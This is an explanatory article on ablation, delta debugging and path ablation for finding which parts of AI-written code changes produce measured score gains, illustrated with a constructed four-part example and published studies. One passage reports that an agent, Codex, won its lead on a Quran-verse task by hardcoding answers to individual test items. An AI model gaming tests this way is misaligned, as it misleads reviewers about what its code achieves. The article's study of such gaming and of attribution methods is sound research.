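# Finding which part of an AI-written change produced a measured gain: ablation and delta debugging

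## The question and a worked example

AI systems that edit code often make several changes at once, such as a new algorithm, a few altered constants, extra calls to a language model and a tidier file. They usually report a single test score for the new program, which is higher than the old program's. Ablation and delta debugging are two ways to find out which of the changes raised the score. Ablation means removing or neutralising a piece of the program and measuring again. Delta debugging is an automated search that tests one subset of the changes after another, looking for a small subset that still produces the gain.

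A single before-and-after comparison can't show which part of an edit produced a gain. Suppose an edit has ten separable pieces. Each can be in or out, so there are 1,024 versions of the program, and the comparison measures only two of them. A ten-point rise could mean that one piece added all ten points, that one added fifteen while another subtracted five, or that two pieces that do nothing separately added ten together. A longer test would measure the rise more precisely but wouldn't rule out any of these explanations.

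### The systems that write such changes

A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it work on files. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) gave their agent tools to open, close and overwrite files and to run commands, then had it edit its own code. Over fifteen rounds, its score on fifty tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports, rose from 17% to 53%. Their plot of the run labels the main improvements with the tool or modification added at each point. The labels show what was new in a round, but not whether it caused the rise. The score also dropped from 44% to 27% in round 13, then reached 53% one round later.

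Commercial agents now do this kind of work in other people's projects. *What Do AI Agents Actually Change?* (2026) lists Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, OpenAI Codex and Claude Code among the agents that independently submit pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a shared codebase). Outsiders cannot see how these agents decide what to change, so the submitted code is the main evidence.

An evolutionary coding agent runs a longer search. It keeps an archive of candidate programs, has one or more language models write variations on them, scores each variation automatically, and selects which programs feed the next round. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 such runs and had a language model label every edit with one or more of nine types, such as architectural change, bug fix or tuning of constants. The model gave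 67.4% of the edits at least two labels. The labels are imperfect, since the model and a human annotator chose exactly the same set for 74.5% of a sample of 200 edits, but these systems clearly do usually produce mixed edits. Pelleriti and colleagues also write that a run's best score can come from new algorithmic structure, a retuned version of an old strategy, a recombination of ideas already in the model, or overfitting to the test.

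The third kind of system is called autoresearch, after a code repository by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. An agent edits the script that trains a small language model, runs the training for a fixed time, keeps the edit if the loss falls and discards it otherwise, and repeats this unattended. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) studied this loop in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, giving each training run five minutes on one graphics processor. The loss was validation bits per byte, roughly the number of bits the trained model needs to encode a byte of text it has not seen.

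Measuring before and after every edit, as a loop like this does, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reported that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, and that a larger model trained 11% faster with the same 20 edits applied. That 11% is the combined effect of all 20 edits. The loop had tested each one separately, but on a smaller model and on top of the edits it had already kept.

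An edit may also differ from the idea behind it. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a loop in which every trial has a stated hypothesis, a code edit and a measured outcome. The outcome tests the whole edit, so if the edit includes a change that the hypothesis leaves out, a better score may come from that change instead.

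### Terms, and the causal question

A *change* is the set of edits that an AI system submits together; programmers also call it a patch. The *baseline* is the program before the change. A *part* is a piece of the change that someone can apply or revert separately, and some papers call it a unit, an edit or a component. The *gain* is the program's score with the whole change minus the baseline's score.

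Write f(S) for the score of the baseline with a set S of parts applied, and P for the set of all the parts. Then

gain = f(P) − f(∅),

where ∅ is the empty set, that is, no parts at all. The causal question about a part x is what the score would have been without it. With everything else left in place, the answer is f(P without x), and the difference from f(P) is what x contributed to the finished program. This is a question about something that did not happen, and in most fields such questions are hard because nobody can rerun the past. Software is kinder: a reviewer can build the program that lacks the part and run it.

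Removing part of a change and measuring again is called *ablation*. If deleting the part would break the program, the experimenter can neutralise it instead, for instance by restoring the old constant. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) provides an example. It gives a coding agent two special actions, one for reading code by its structure and one for editing it that way. Removing the reading action, with all other components fixed, lowered the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved at the first attempt by 7.8 points when the agent ran on Qwen3-32B and by 5.2 points on GPT-5-mini. Removing the editing action lowered it by 3.2 points on Qwen3-32B and 1.4 points on GPT-5-mini. The effect of each action therefore depended on the model the agent used.

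*MLE-STAR* (2025) describes a machine-learning engineering system in which an agent runs the ablations. The agent writes a script that modifies or disables two or three parts of the current program and prints which one contributes most. The system then focuses its next edits on that part.

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) tested whether each block of changed lines in a patch was needed to pass a task's tests. They took patches that had passed, reverted one block at a time, and reran the tests. A block counted as needed if the tests then failed. Across 6,728 patches on SWE-bench Verified, on average 11% of a patch's code blocks were unneeded. Passing is a coarser measure than a score in points, and an unneeded block can still affect what the program does. Of the unneeded blocks that the researchers tested with further inputs, 89% changed the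 program's behavior.

"Without this part" also leaves open whether the other parts are present. We can measure the effect of removing x from the full change or the effect of adding x alone, f({x}) − f(∅), and the two may differ. When they do, dividing the gain among the parts requires a rule, such as the Shapley value, which is a part's average contribution over all orders of adding the parts.

### What depends on the answer

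A reviewer who merges a change accepts every part of it, including parts that don't improve the score. Someone has to read and maintain each part, and pay on every run for any extra model calls it makes. The leaderboard rules for nanochat, a small open codebase for training language models, reflect this. In the copy that Mintlify hosts, an entry must beat the record time and work across model sizes, and it must not significantly bloat the codebase or be "too esoteric or hacky". A faster time shows only that the entry meets the first requirement, so someone has to check the individual edits against the others.

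Passing the tests is a poor guide to what maintainers will accept. Goel and colleagues cite a study by Whitfill and colleagues in which maintainers would have declined to merge roughly half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests. Agents also make many unnecessary changes. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) found that coding agents kept refactoring code that needed no further change, and that a single turn could alter thousands of lines in larger codebases. Sometimes the reviewer doesn't even get a measurement of the gain. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (Peng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compared 324 performance pull requests by agents with 83 by humans, and found explicit validation of the performance claim in 45.7% of the agents' requests and 63.6% of the humans'.

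Reuse raises the stakes, because whoever carries an idea into another program has to know which idea to carry. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures*, let coding agents redesign programs in which a language model guides a robot. For MapGPT, a navigation program, one of the searches produced a version with three edits: new decision rules, tags on the history of past moves, and a "deadband" that makes the program tolerate noise in elevation. On episodes that the search had never used, this version succeeded 46.0% of the time against 39.4% for the baseline, a gain of 6.6 points. The researchers then applied each edit alone to the baseline:

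- The deadband added 5.2 points.
- The decision rules changed the score by −0.2, far less than the spread between repeated runs.
- The history tags lowered it by 3.6.

The history tags arrived with a 6.6-point gain, but that was little reason to expect them to help elsewhere. The agents that ran the search had not worked out which edit mattered. Because the researchers knew, they also knew what to try on physical robots. There, a similar elevation-tolerant edit from another of the searches raised successes from 18 to 24 out of 48 episodes. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because each version had only one run.

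Knowing which part of a change produced a gain also affects what we should believe about the system that wrote it. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) asked two agents, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, to write a program that finds which verses of the Quran occur in a noisy transcript of a recitation. Each agent had three runs, and the mean error was 0.078 for Claude Code and 0.007 for Codex. All six runs arrived at the same general algorithm, although the scores alone could suggest that Codex had found a far better one. Codex gained its decisive lead in its later experiments, largely by writing answers to individual test items into the code. Its final programs each contained between 19 and 41 hardcoded verse numbers.

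In the follow-up, Askarbekuly and colleagues made four changes at once. They added a hidden test set, told the agents about it, removed the expected answers from the error reports, and isolated the runs from one another. The hardcoding disappeared, but the researchers were now in the reviewer's position. They credit the four changes only as a group, and say that finding how much each contributed would take another experiment that varied them separately.

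### A constructed example

The following case is constructed. No agent wrote this change, and the scores are invented and exact, with none of the run-to-run noise of real measurements. An agent edits a program that answers questions with the help of a language model, and its change has four parts:

- **A** replaces the program's search algorithm with a new one. This is the idea that the agent advertises.
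- **B** calls the model five times per question and takes a majority vote over the answers. The baseline calls it once.
- **C** raises the limit on the length of the model's output.
- **D** is a refactor. It reorganises the code and has no effect on the score in any combination.

The changes in this example are ordinary. For instance, one of the redesigned robot programs in Zhou and colleagues' work also included a vote over several model calls. There, a three-sample vote on its own lowered the success rate by 7.0 points. B performs better than that in the constructed case.

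A reviewer can apply or revert each part separately, and every combination runs. Four parts make sixteen versions of the program. Since D never moves the score, eight rows cover them all:

| Parts applied to the baseline | Score |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 60 |
| A | 60 |
| B | 68 |
| C | 61 |
| A + B | 68 |
| A + C | 66 |
| B + C | 69 |
| A + B + C | 72 |

The last row adds D and is the full change the agent submitted, so the gain is 72 − 60 = 12 points. A reviewer would usually receive only the first and last scores and the agent's summary, which credits A with the gain.

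## Cutting a change into parts that can be tested

The constructed example came with its four parts already separated. A real change arrives as a diff, a list of the lines that disappeared from the old files and the lines that appeared in the new ones. Somebody has to turn that list into parts before any ablation can start. There are several ways to do it, running roughly from fine to coarse:

- Single lines. *Automated patch minimization for bug origin finding*, a programmer's blog post, describes a script that works this way on a 6,000-line patch. It deletes lines in smaller and smaller batches and keeps a deletion whenever the bug under study still appears.
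- Syntax-tree nodes. A compiler reads a program as a tree, in which functions contain statements and statements contain expressions. Each part is one node that the change inserts, deletes, moves or updates.
- Hunks. A hunk is an unbroken run of changed lines within one file. Goel and colleagues also join two runs if only one unchanged line lies between them, and they count a new file as a single block.
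- Functions and module-level constants. Each definition is a part, however many of its lines changed.
- Groups by purpose. A reviewer or a language model collects all the edits that serve one aim, wherever they are. Parts A to D of the example are of this kind.

Hunks are the easiest to count. Yi, Gay and Leitner (2026), in *Do AI Models Dream of Faster Code?*, gave four language models 65 performance problems from open-source Java projects. They then compared the patches that compiled and passed the tests with the ones that developers had written:

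| Who wrote the patch | Mean hunks | Range | Mean lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 3.7 | 1–14 | 35.1 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 2.1 | 1–15 | 19.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.9 | 1–14 | 32.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.8 | 1–10 | 36.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3.0 | 1–9 | 44.3 |

Three hunks make only eight combinations, so a reviewer could measure every one. But the hunks may be large enough to contain several unrelated edits. DeepSeek R1 changed about 15 lines per hunk, compared with about 9 for the developers.

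These counts are probably low for the changes that agents now submit. Yi and colleagues chose only problems whose human fix touched at most three files, and the models answered prompts instead of working freely in a repository. Goel and colleagues' agent patches had about 4.5 blocks each on SWE-bench Verified and 28 on DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, collected patches that agents had built up over repeated rounds of development. The median patch changed seven files, and the median number of hunks was 21 in one of the two datasets and 24 in the other. Even 21 hunks can be combined in more than two million ways. Evolved code can have far more edits, and one GPU program had 1,394.

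### How the cut limits the answer

An ablation can give credit only to the parts on the list. Suppose that A, the new search algorithm in the constructed example, spans three files: a module with the algorithm, the main loop that calls it, and a settings file that switches it on. With B and C already in place, adding all of A raises the score from 69 to 72. But if each file is tested as a separate part, adding the module alone leaves the score at 69, because nothing calls it. Adding the settings alone also does nothing, and adding the new main loop alone crashes the program. A reviewer would conclude from these results that the algorithm is worthless.

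Removing the files one at a time from the full change has the opposite problem. Each removal either eliminates the whole three-point gain or crashes the program, so every file seems responsible for all of it.

A cut can also be too coarse. If a reviewer treats A and C as one part, perhaps because the agent described them together, adding that part raises the baseline score from 60 to 66. The reviewer then can't learn that A alone adds nothing and C alone adds one point, because the two are never tested separately.

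Constants inside new code are harder to separate. Suppose the new algorithm keeps the eight best candidates at each step. The diff marks the whole function as new, so the number 8 sits inside one large hunk, and the old program has no value to restore. The reviewer can still treat the constant as a separate part, but has to pick a reference value to compare it with, and how much credit the constant gets for the gain depends on that choice.

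Cutting a patch into smaller parts doesn't necessarily separate their effects. Jiang and colleagues turned 131 agent patches into sequences of commits and recorded the commit from which each newly passing test kept passing. Making each hunk its own commit produced about 30 commits per patch, yet on average a single commit accounted for 61% of the newly passing tests. Their own tool, RucTangle, uses a language-model agent to group the edits by purpose. It produced fewer than nine commits per patch, and the largest share was 55%. A likely reason is that a test passes only once the last hunk it needs is added, so that hunk gets the credit for all of them.

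One compromise is to start with large groups of edits and divide only the ones that matter. *TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) takes its first groups from the agent's log, putting all the edits between one test run and the next into one group. It can then divide a group by file, and then into single edits. In one repair of the Linux kernel, an agent had changed 21 lines in five hunks over three rounds of editing. *TRIM* could remove the first two rounds as whole groups. In the third, a single three-line edit was enough for the repair, and it matched the human fix.

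### Dependencies between parts

Many combinations of parts don't produce a working program. Suppose part 1 defines a function, parts 2 and 3 call it, and part 4 has nothing to do with it. Of the sixteen subsets, six contain a call to a function that doesn't exist. A reviewer can rule these out in advance:

1. For each part, list what it defines and what it uses.
2. Draw a graph with an arrow from each part to every part that it needs. Here the arrows run from 2 to 1 and from 3 to 1.
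3. Where arrows form a loop, merge the parts in the loop into one, since none of them works without the others.
4. Put the remaining parts in an order in which each comes after the parts it needs.
5. Test only the subsets that contain everything their members need. In this case there are ten.

*Fixseeker* (2025), a method for spotting unannounced security fixes, draws arrows between hunks for calls, and also when one hunk uses data that another sets or when one decides whether another runs. Standard tools draw such graphs for a single version of a program, but a change involves two, because its deleted lines exist only in the old version and its added lines only in the new one. *LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (2025) therefore merges the graphs of both versions before it looks for dependencies.

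Some pairs of edits have to be applied together because the program breaks whichever one is applied first. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a program that keeps its storage backends in a dictionary and picks one by name when it starts. One edit replaces the entry `local` with `sqlite`, and another changes the default name from `local` to `sqlite`. With either edit alone, the program looks up a name that isn't in the dictionary and fails to load, so the two edits have to become one part. A Python syntax check would miss this, so Jiang and colleagues instead check that the test framework can load the tests.

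Cutting a change mechanically often produces versions that fail that check. With one commit per file, every version could load in 72.5% of the 131 histories. With one commit per hunk, the figure was 62.6%, even though the researchers had ordered the commits by their dependencies. When a version fails, RucTangle first reorders the commits, then asks the agent to regroup or split them, and finally merges neighbouring commits until the program loads. All 131 of its histories passed. However, the check only covers versions made by adding commits in order, and an ablation may need others. For example, removing only the third of eight commits from the finished program creates a version that the check never built.

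Dependencies can even come from the patching tool. The script in the blog post reduced its 6,000 lines to two small edits, one of which had nothing to do with the bug. The file had several methods called `pack`, and the patch program needed the extra edit to find the right one.

#### Cutting by syntax

Cutting a change along the structure of the program should avoid some of these failures. Nekrassova (2018), in *Application of the Delta Debugging Algorithm to Fine-Grained Automated Localization*, points out that a large random set of text chunks is unlikely to compile, and that a single chunk can span dozens of lines. Comparing syntax trees instead of text gives smaller parts, recognises code that has only moved, and ignores formatting. It also gives more parts, and so more combinations to try. On regressions from a large Java business system, she found that using syntax trees made the search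 faster and more accurate.

Hashimoto, Mori and Izumida (2018), in *Automated Patch Extraction via Syntax- and Semantics-Aware Delta Debugging*, go a step further. They compare the syntax trees of the old and new Java programs, then apply rules about syntax and meaning to divide the differences into components that should be independent. Delta debugging then searches over the components. They compared this with a delta debugging tool that uses plain text differences:

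- On 194 bug fixes from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, the extracted patches were 50% smaller on average, for 5% more test runs.
- On eight regressions from six open-source projects, the patches were 73% smaller, for 40% more test runs.

The first result is based on far more cases. Both results concern tests that pass or fail, so they show that syntax-aware cutting can isolate a bug or a fix more narrowly, but not how well it would divide a gain measured in points.

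The rules also miss some dependencies. In *C2D2*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran *DD/Java*, which implements Hashimoto and colleagues' method, on a commit that had introduced a bug. The program found 23 supposedly independent parts but missed three dependencies. For instance, one part changed a parameter's type in an interface and another made the same change in a class that implements the interface, so neither compiles without the other.

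The result depends on how the experimenter treats a version that doesn't compile. Delta debugging classes it as "unresolved", a third outcome besides pass and fail. ProbDD, the search method in Song and colleagues' example, had no such category and treated each compile error as evidence that the missing parts mattered. It ended with six parts when three were enough. Goel and colleagues count a block as needed when they can't revert it, which also tends to overcount the needed parts. When a gain is measured in points, a version that doesn't run has no score, and recording it as zero would greatly overstate the contribution of whichever part was missing.

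Discarding broken versions is safe but wasteful when there are many, so Song and colleagues try to repair them. Their tool estimates how likely each part is to depend on each of the others, updates the estimates after every failed compile, and adds or drops parts until the program compiles. On a set of real regressions, it reached the best possible reduction 38% more often than ProbDD.

### Rewritten files

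Agents sometimes return a whole new file instead of an edit. If the new version reorders the functions and reformats every line, the textual diff is a single hunk that deletes the entire old file and adds the new one, so reverting that hunk undoes the whole change.

How much a model rewrites depends partly on the required answer format. *IaC-Guard-V* (2026) measured the size of repairs to Terraform files, which describe cloud infrastructure, as the number of changed lines divided by the number of original lines. With plain prompts, the median was 0.478 for the open model Maverick and between 0.162 and 0.227 for the Claude models. When the models had to give specific changes in a fixed format, every model's median fell to between 0.067 and 0.086. These smaller repairs were correct less often than repairs that the models could retry after a failed check.

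A reviewer who has only the rewritten file must reconstruct the parts:

1. Run both versions through the same formatter, so that spacing and line breaks no longer differ.
2. Parse both versions and match their functions, first by name and then, for functions that have a new name, by the similarity of their contents.
3. Make a part of each matched function that differs, each new or deleted function, and each changed constant. Divide large functions further if their pieces can run separately.
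4. Apply all the parts to the old program and check that the result is the rewritten file.

Measuring the program again with none of the parts and with all of them is also useful. In the constructed example, the scores should still be 60 and 72. If either differs, the reconstruction has added or lost something.

The agent's log can save much of this work if the agent wrote the file in several steps. Goel and colleagues could rebuild the final patch exactly from the logged edits in 96.7% of their SWE-bench Verified runs. If the agent wrote the file all at once, the log contains the same single block as the diff. New files present the same problem. RucTangle starts by treating each new file as one change but lets its agent divide it, while Nekrassova's prototype keeps it whole and so may report an entire file as the cause of a bug.

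### Reverting, disabling and replacing a part

There are three ways to take a part out, and the resulting score means something different for each.

Reverting a part puts the old code back, and every score in the constructed example comes from reverting. With A reverted, the score falls from 72 to 69, so the new search algorithm scores three points more than the old one when the other parts are in place. A reviewer deciding whether to accept a part usually wants this comparison, because the project keeps the old code if the reviewer rejects the part.

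Disabling a part switches it off and puts nothing in its place. With A disabled, the program wouldn't search at all, and its score might fall well below 69. Most of that fall would come from losing search, which the baseline had before the agent changed anything. If the part has no predecessor, such as a cache in a program that never had one, disabling it is the same as reverting it. Disabling makes little sense for a constant like C, because removing the limit on output length just sets it to infinity.

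Replacing a part means substituting something simple that does the same job. A reviewer could swap A, the new algorithm, for a random search that tries the same number of candidates. If the score stayed at 72, the number of candidates would explain the gain better than the algorithm's design. A poor substitute makes almost any part look valuable. Sometimes replacement is the only option because the rest of the change no longer fits the old function. The reviewer then has to write an adapter or a stand-in, and that new code can also affect the score.

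Scores from different kinds of removal shouldn't be ranked together. MLE-STAR's ablation scripts may mix them by modifying one part and disabling another. The disabled part can then rank highest only because the program had nothing to use in its place.

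## Removing or adding one part at a time

Once a reviewer can revert each part of a change separately, the cheapest experiment is to vary one part and leave the rest alone. The reviewer can start either from the finished program or from the baseline. As before, f(S) is the score of the baseline with the parts in S applied, and P is the set of all the parts. The two measurements of a part x are

leave-one-out(x) = f(P) − f(P without x)

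add-one-in(x) = f({x}) − f(∅).

Leave-one-out is the number of points the full change loses when x goes. Add-one-in is the number of points the baseline gains when x arrives alone. In the constructed example the full change scores 72 and the baseline 60, which gives these values:

| Part | Score without it | Leave-one-out | Score with it alone | Add-one-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, new search algorithm | 69 | 3 | 60 | 0 |
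| B, majority vote | 66 | 6 | 68 | 8 |
| C, longer output | 68 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| D, refactor | 72 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Sum | | 13 | | 9 |

Neither column adds up to the 12-point gain, because the effect of some parts depends on which others are present. The measurement for A shows only that removing it from the finished program lowers the score by 3 points, not that A produced 3 of the 12 points.

Which measurement to use depends on the decision. A reviewer deciding whether to leave A out before merging the change needs leave-one-out, which shows that doing so would lose 3 points. A developer who wants to add only A to the old program needs add-one-in, which shows that it would gain nothing. For B, both numbers are useful to whoever pays for the five model calls per question. Removing B from the finished program loses 6 points, but B alone would have gained 8 of the 12 points without a new algorithm.

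Researchers use the same two measurements on input features to explain the predictions of machine-learning models. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) lists removing and including an individual feature as separate ways to summarise its influence, alongside the Shapley value. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that some summary is necessary because the number of feature combinations grows exponentially. Leave-one-out and add-one-in each need only a few of those combinations. Together they need ten of the sixteen versions of a change with four parts, and 42 of about a million with twenty parts.

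### Reading published ablations

Papers about AI systems often include a leave-one-out table, and readers easily mistake the losses it lists for shares of the gain. *SolidCoder* (2026) describes a pipeline that makes GPT-4o plan, simulate and run its code before submitting it. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the pipeline raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 34.6 percentage points over GPT-4o alone. Removing planning lowered the result by 23.7 points, and removing simulation lowered it by 13.0. These two losses alone add up to 36.7 points, which is more than the whole gain.

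*SolidCoder* uses a benchmark of intermediate difficulty, a choice worth copying. Current models already solve over 95% of the problems in HumanEval, an easier set, and every version scores low on APPS, a harder one. Either set would have hidden differences between components, because when scores have little room to change, a leave-one-out value of zero is weak evidence that the component has no effect.

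*AblateCell* (2026) describes a system of agents that reproduces "virtual cell" models in biology and then ablates them. Its leave-one-out rule counts a component as critical if removing it changes the score, in either direction, by at least 5% of the full score. In the constructed example, 5% of 72 is 3.6 points, so B and C are critical and A isn't, even though removing A loses a quarter of the gain. The baseline already had most of those 72 points, so for a change to an existing program, a cut-off relative to the gain makes more sense. The reviewer should also record whether removing a part raised or lowered the score, since the rule counts a part that badly hurts the score as critical too.

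Zhou and colleagues used add-one-in for their robot-navigation ablations, measuring each edit only against the baseline. The separate effects of the three MapGPT edits add up to 1.4 points, but together the edits gained 6.6. Noise could account for some of the difference, since scores varied by a point or two between passes. The history tags lowered the score on their own, but these tests don't show whether removing them from the finished version would raise or lower its score.

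The results are easier to interpret when one edit has a much larger effect than the others. A different search on the same program produced a change that gained 5.6 points. One of its edits, which combined tolerance to elevation noise with reworded headings, gained 5.7 on its own, while another, a rule for when to stop, gained 0.3. In a program that explores a building to answer questions, no edit stood out this way. Four edits tested separately added 2.0, 1.7, 0.7 and −0.6 points. The whole change gained 3.3, but the confidence interval included zero, so it was unclear whether there was a gain to explain.

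### Redundant parts

Leave-one-out gives misleading results when two parts do the same job. Suppose, in a program separate from the constructed example, that an agent fixes one parsing error both where the program reads its input and where it uses the input. Either fix alone raises the score from 60 to 65, and both together also give 65. Removing either fix leaves the score at 65 because the other still catches the error, so leave-one-out measures a contribution of zero for each. A reviewer who therefore deletes both lowers the score to 60.

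Add-one-in would credit each fix with 5 points, which exposes the redundancy but counts the same 5 points twice. It also misses any part that helps only when another part is present. In the constructed example, A adds nothing alone but adds 5 points once C is in place (66 against 61).

A leave-one-out value holds only for the program on which the reviewer measured it, so a simple precaution is to remove one part at a time and measure again after each removal. *ScientistTwo* (2026) describes an AI research system with a loop of this kind. One agent plans ablations of the best idea so far, and another edits the code to run them. A third reads the results and decides whether the idea is good or needs refining. If the idea changes, the system plans new ablations for the updated version.

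### A path from the old version to the new one

Fawcett and Hoos (2016), in *Analysing differences between algorithm configurations through ablation*, dealt with a similar problem before coding agents existed. Automatic tuners can change dozens of a program's settings at once, and its developers then want to know which of the changes mattered. Their method, here called path ablation, moves from the old configuration to the new one, one setting at a time:

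1. List the settings that differ between the two configurations.
2. Apply each of these separately to the current version, and measure every resulting version on the same problems.
3. Keep the version that performs best, even if it is worse than the current one.
4. Repeat with the remaining settings until the current version is the new configuration.

The same procedure works for parts of a code change. In the constructed example, the score starts at 60. The procedure adds B first because B raises the score to 68, while C raises it to 61 and A and D leave it at 60. It adds C second because C raises the score to 69, while A and D again change nothing. Adding A then raises the score to 72, and adding D last leaves it there. The four steps add 8, 1, 3 and 0 points.

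These steps add up to the full gain of 12, as they would on any path, because each starts where the previous one ended. They don't divide the gain fairly, though, because a part's share can depend on the order. If the reviewer had added A first, then C, then B, the steps would have been worth 0, 6 and 6. The path is more useful for deciding how much of a change to adopt. For example, a reviewer who stops after B gets two thirds of the gain from one part.

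Taking the best step each time can miss a pair of parts that work only together, so Fawcett and Hoos also ran the method backwards. The reverse path starts from the new configuration and at each step undoes the setting whose removal reduces performance least. In the constructed example, it undoes D, A, C and B in that order and gives every part the same credit as the forward path, but on real programs the two paths can give different credit.

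The tests covered five setups: SPEAR for logical satisfiability, CPLEX for mixed integer programming, and LPG for planning in three domains. The tuner had changed between 20 and 35 settings in each setup, but changing just one to four of them was always enough to get at least 95% of the improvement. For SPEAR, one setting out of 21 gave 99.92% of the improvement. For CPLEX, one setting gave 87.64% and three gave 99.58%.

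The SPEAR figure depends heavily on the scoring method, which took the mean running time but counted each failed run as ten times the time limit. On the test problems this mean fell from 570 seconds to 1.3, while the median running time hardly changed, from 0.50 to 0.53 seconds. The one setting let SPEAR solve problems it used to fail on, and this accounts for nearly all of the gain on that measure. The setting may have contributed little on typical problems.

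#### Where the path misleads

The LPG runs show how one part can matter only because it enables another. The setting `hpar_cut_neighb` has an effect only when a second setting, `vicinato`, takes certain values. In the depots planning domain, changing `vicinato` at step 15 of the path left performance the same. Changing `hpar_cut_neighb` at the last step then cut the mean time from 1.01 to 0.66 seconds, a larger saving than at any step except the first.

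The order of the steps is therefore a poor ranking of importance. *Facilitating Database Tuning with Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2021) ranks database settings by this order, averaged over paths to several good configurations. Averaging helps if the order varies by chance, but a setting that always depends on another being changed first will come late on every path. Fawcett and Hoos propose applying such a setting together with the ones it depends on. In a prototype that did so, the LPG pair moved to a much earlier step. For code changes, merging dependent parts before the ablation serves the same purpose.

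The depots runs also show that add-one-in can give a very different result from a part's effect in the finished program. Changing only the `ri_list` setting from its default to its tuned value raised the mean time on the test problems from 22 to 372 seconds. The same change made no noticeable difference on the path, where seven other settings had already changed.

In another planning domain, zenotravel, the two most important settings on the forward path were entirely different from the two on the backward path. One pair gave 86% of the improvement and the other gave 88%. Each pair can therefore produce most of the improvement without the other, so the redundancy problem applies to pairs of settings as well as to single parts. Running the path in only one direction would have missed one of the pairs.

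Path ablation can also help with reusing a tuned configuration on a different kind of problem. When Fawcett and Hoos ran the configuration tuned for a third domain, satellite, on depots problems, its penalised mean time was 2,644 seconds, against 38 for the default. With only the first two settings from the satellite path, the mean fell to 6.2 seconds, because the later steps had fitted the program to satellite problems. Stopping early didn't always help. On zenotravel problems, no early stop on either of the other two paths beat the default.

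The method needs more measurements than leave-one-out. With p parts it tests up to p(p + 1)/2 versions, which is 325 for 25 parts. Fawcett and Hoos reduced the work by dropping a candidate as soon as it was clearly worse than the others, which cut the SPEAR analysis from about five days of processor time to just over one.

### Delta Residue Attribution

Goel and colleagues applied leave-one-out to thousands of patches by coding agents. They call their method Delta Residue Attribution, where the residue is the part of a patch that its tests don't need. It starts from a patch that passed and the log of the agent's steps:

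1. Replay the logged file edits on the original files, and record for every line which step last wrote or deleted it. Discard the run if the result differs from the submitted patch.
2. Divide the patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, and trace each block to the latest step that touched it.
3. Label that step by its purpose, such as reproducing the bug, testing a hypothesis, writing the fix or refining it. Two fixed rules cover the clear cases, and a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, labels the rest.
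4. Revert each block on its own and rerun the task's tests to see whether it is needed.

The necessity share of a patch is the fraction of its blocks that are needed. Goel and colleagues illustrate it with a function that should return nothing for an empty date but raises an error. An agent's patch has four blocks: a type check, a debugging message, the fix and a renamed variable. Only reverting the fix makes the test fail, so the share is 1/4. A share of 1 means that the patch is 1-minimal, so removing any single block makes a test fail.

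They graded 7,660 passing patches from 18 models, all of which had worked through the same agent program, GitHub Copilot CLI. Of these patches, 932 were for DeepSWE and the rest for SWE-bench Verified. Developers' patches contain code that the tests don't need as well, so the researchers graded those in the same way. They compared only blocks of program code, because SWE-bench resets the test files before grading and an edit to a test could never count as needed. The mean necessity shares were close:

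| Benchmark | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.887 | 0.864 |
| DeepSWE | 0.797 | 0.785 |

By this measure, agents leave no more unneeded code than people do, even though the median model on SWE-bench Verified changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer. Of the edits beyond the needed code, 61% were to tests and 13% were to documentation. On DeepSWE, where the tasks are to build features, 58% of such edits were to code.

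Patches with a single code block inflate the SWE-bench Verified averages. Reverting the only block brings the bug back, so the share of needed blocks in such a patch is always 1, and half of the developers' patches are of this kind. Among patches with two or more code blocks, the average share falls to about 0.75 for agents and 0.73 for developers. Agents are still slightly ahead, but roughly a quarter of the blocks in these patches are unneeded.

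On SWE-bench Verified, 11 of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than developers did, four showed no clear difference, and three versions of Gemini Flash left more. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved almost the same share of tasks (80.6% and 81.4%), but Claude Sonnet 5 left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task and Gemini 3.7 Flash left 1.23. Across all the models, the share of tasks solved had almost no correlation with the necessity share (−0.10). On DeepSWE the correlation was −0.59, so models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code.

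In the replayed logs, 83% of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks on SWE-bench Verified came from steps in which the agent was writing its fix. Only 154 came from debugging steps, so stripping out debug messages would remove very little. A reviewer can't recognise most of the unneeded code by its appearance, because the agent wrote it as part of the solution.

#### A stronger oracle

A block that the tests don't need may still do something useful that they fail to check. To find out, Goel and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts that called the code around each unneeded block. They ran the scripts on the agent's full patch, on the same patch without the block, and on the developer's patch. The 3,559 unneeded agent blocks that they tested this way fall into four groups:

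- For 35.5%, the developer's version behaved like the agent's full patch. The block did something that the developer had also done and the tests had missed.
- For 44.6%, the developer's version behaved like the patch without the block, so the agent had added behaviour that the developer had not.
- For about 8%, the comparison was mixed or matched neither version.
- For 11.5%, the scripts found no difference.

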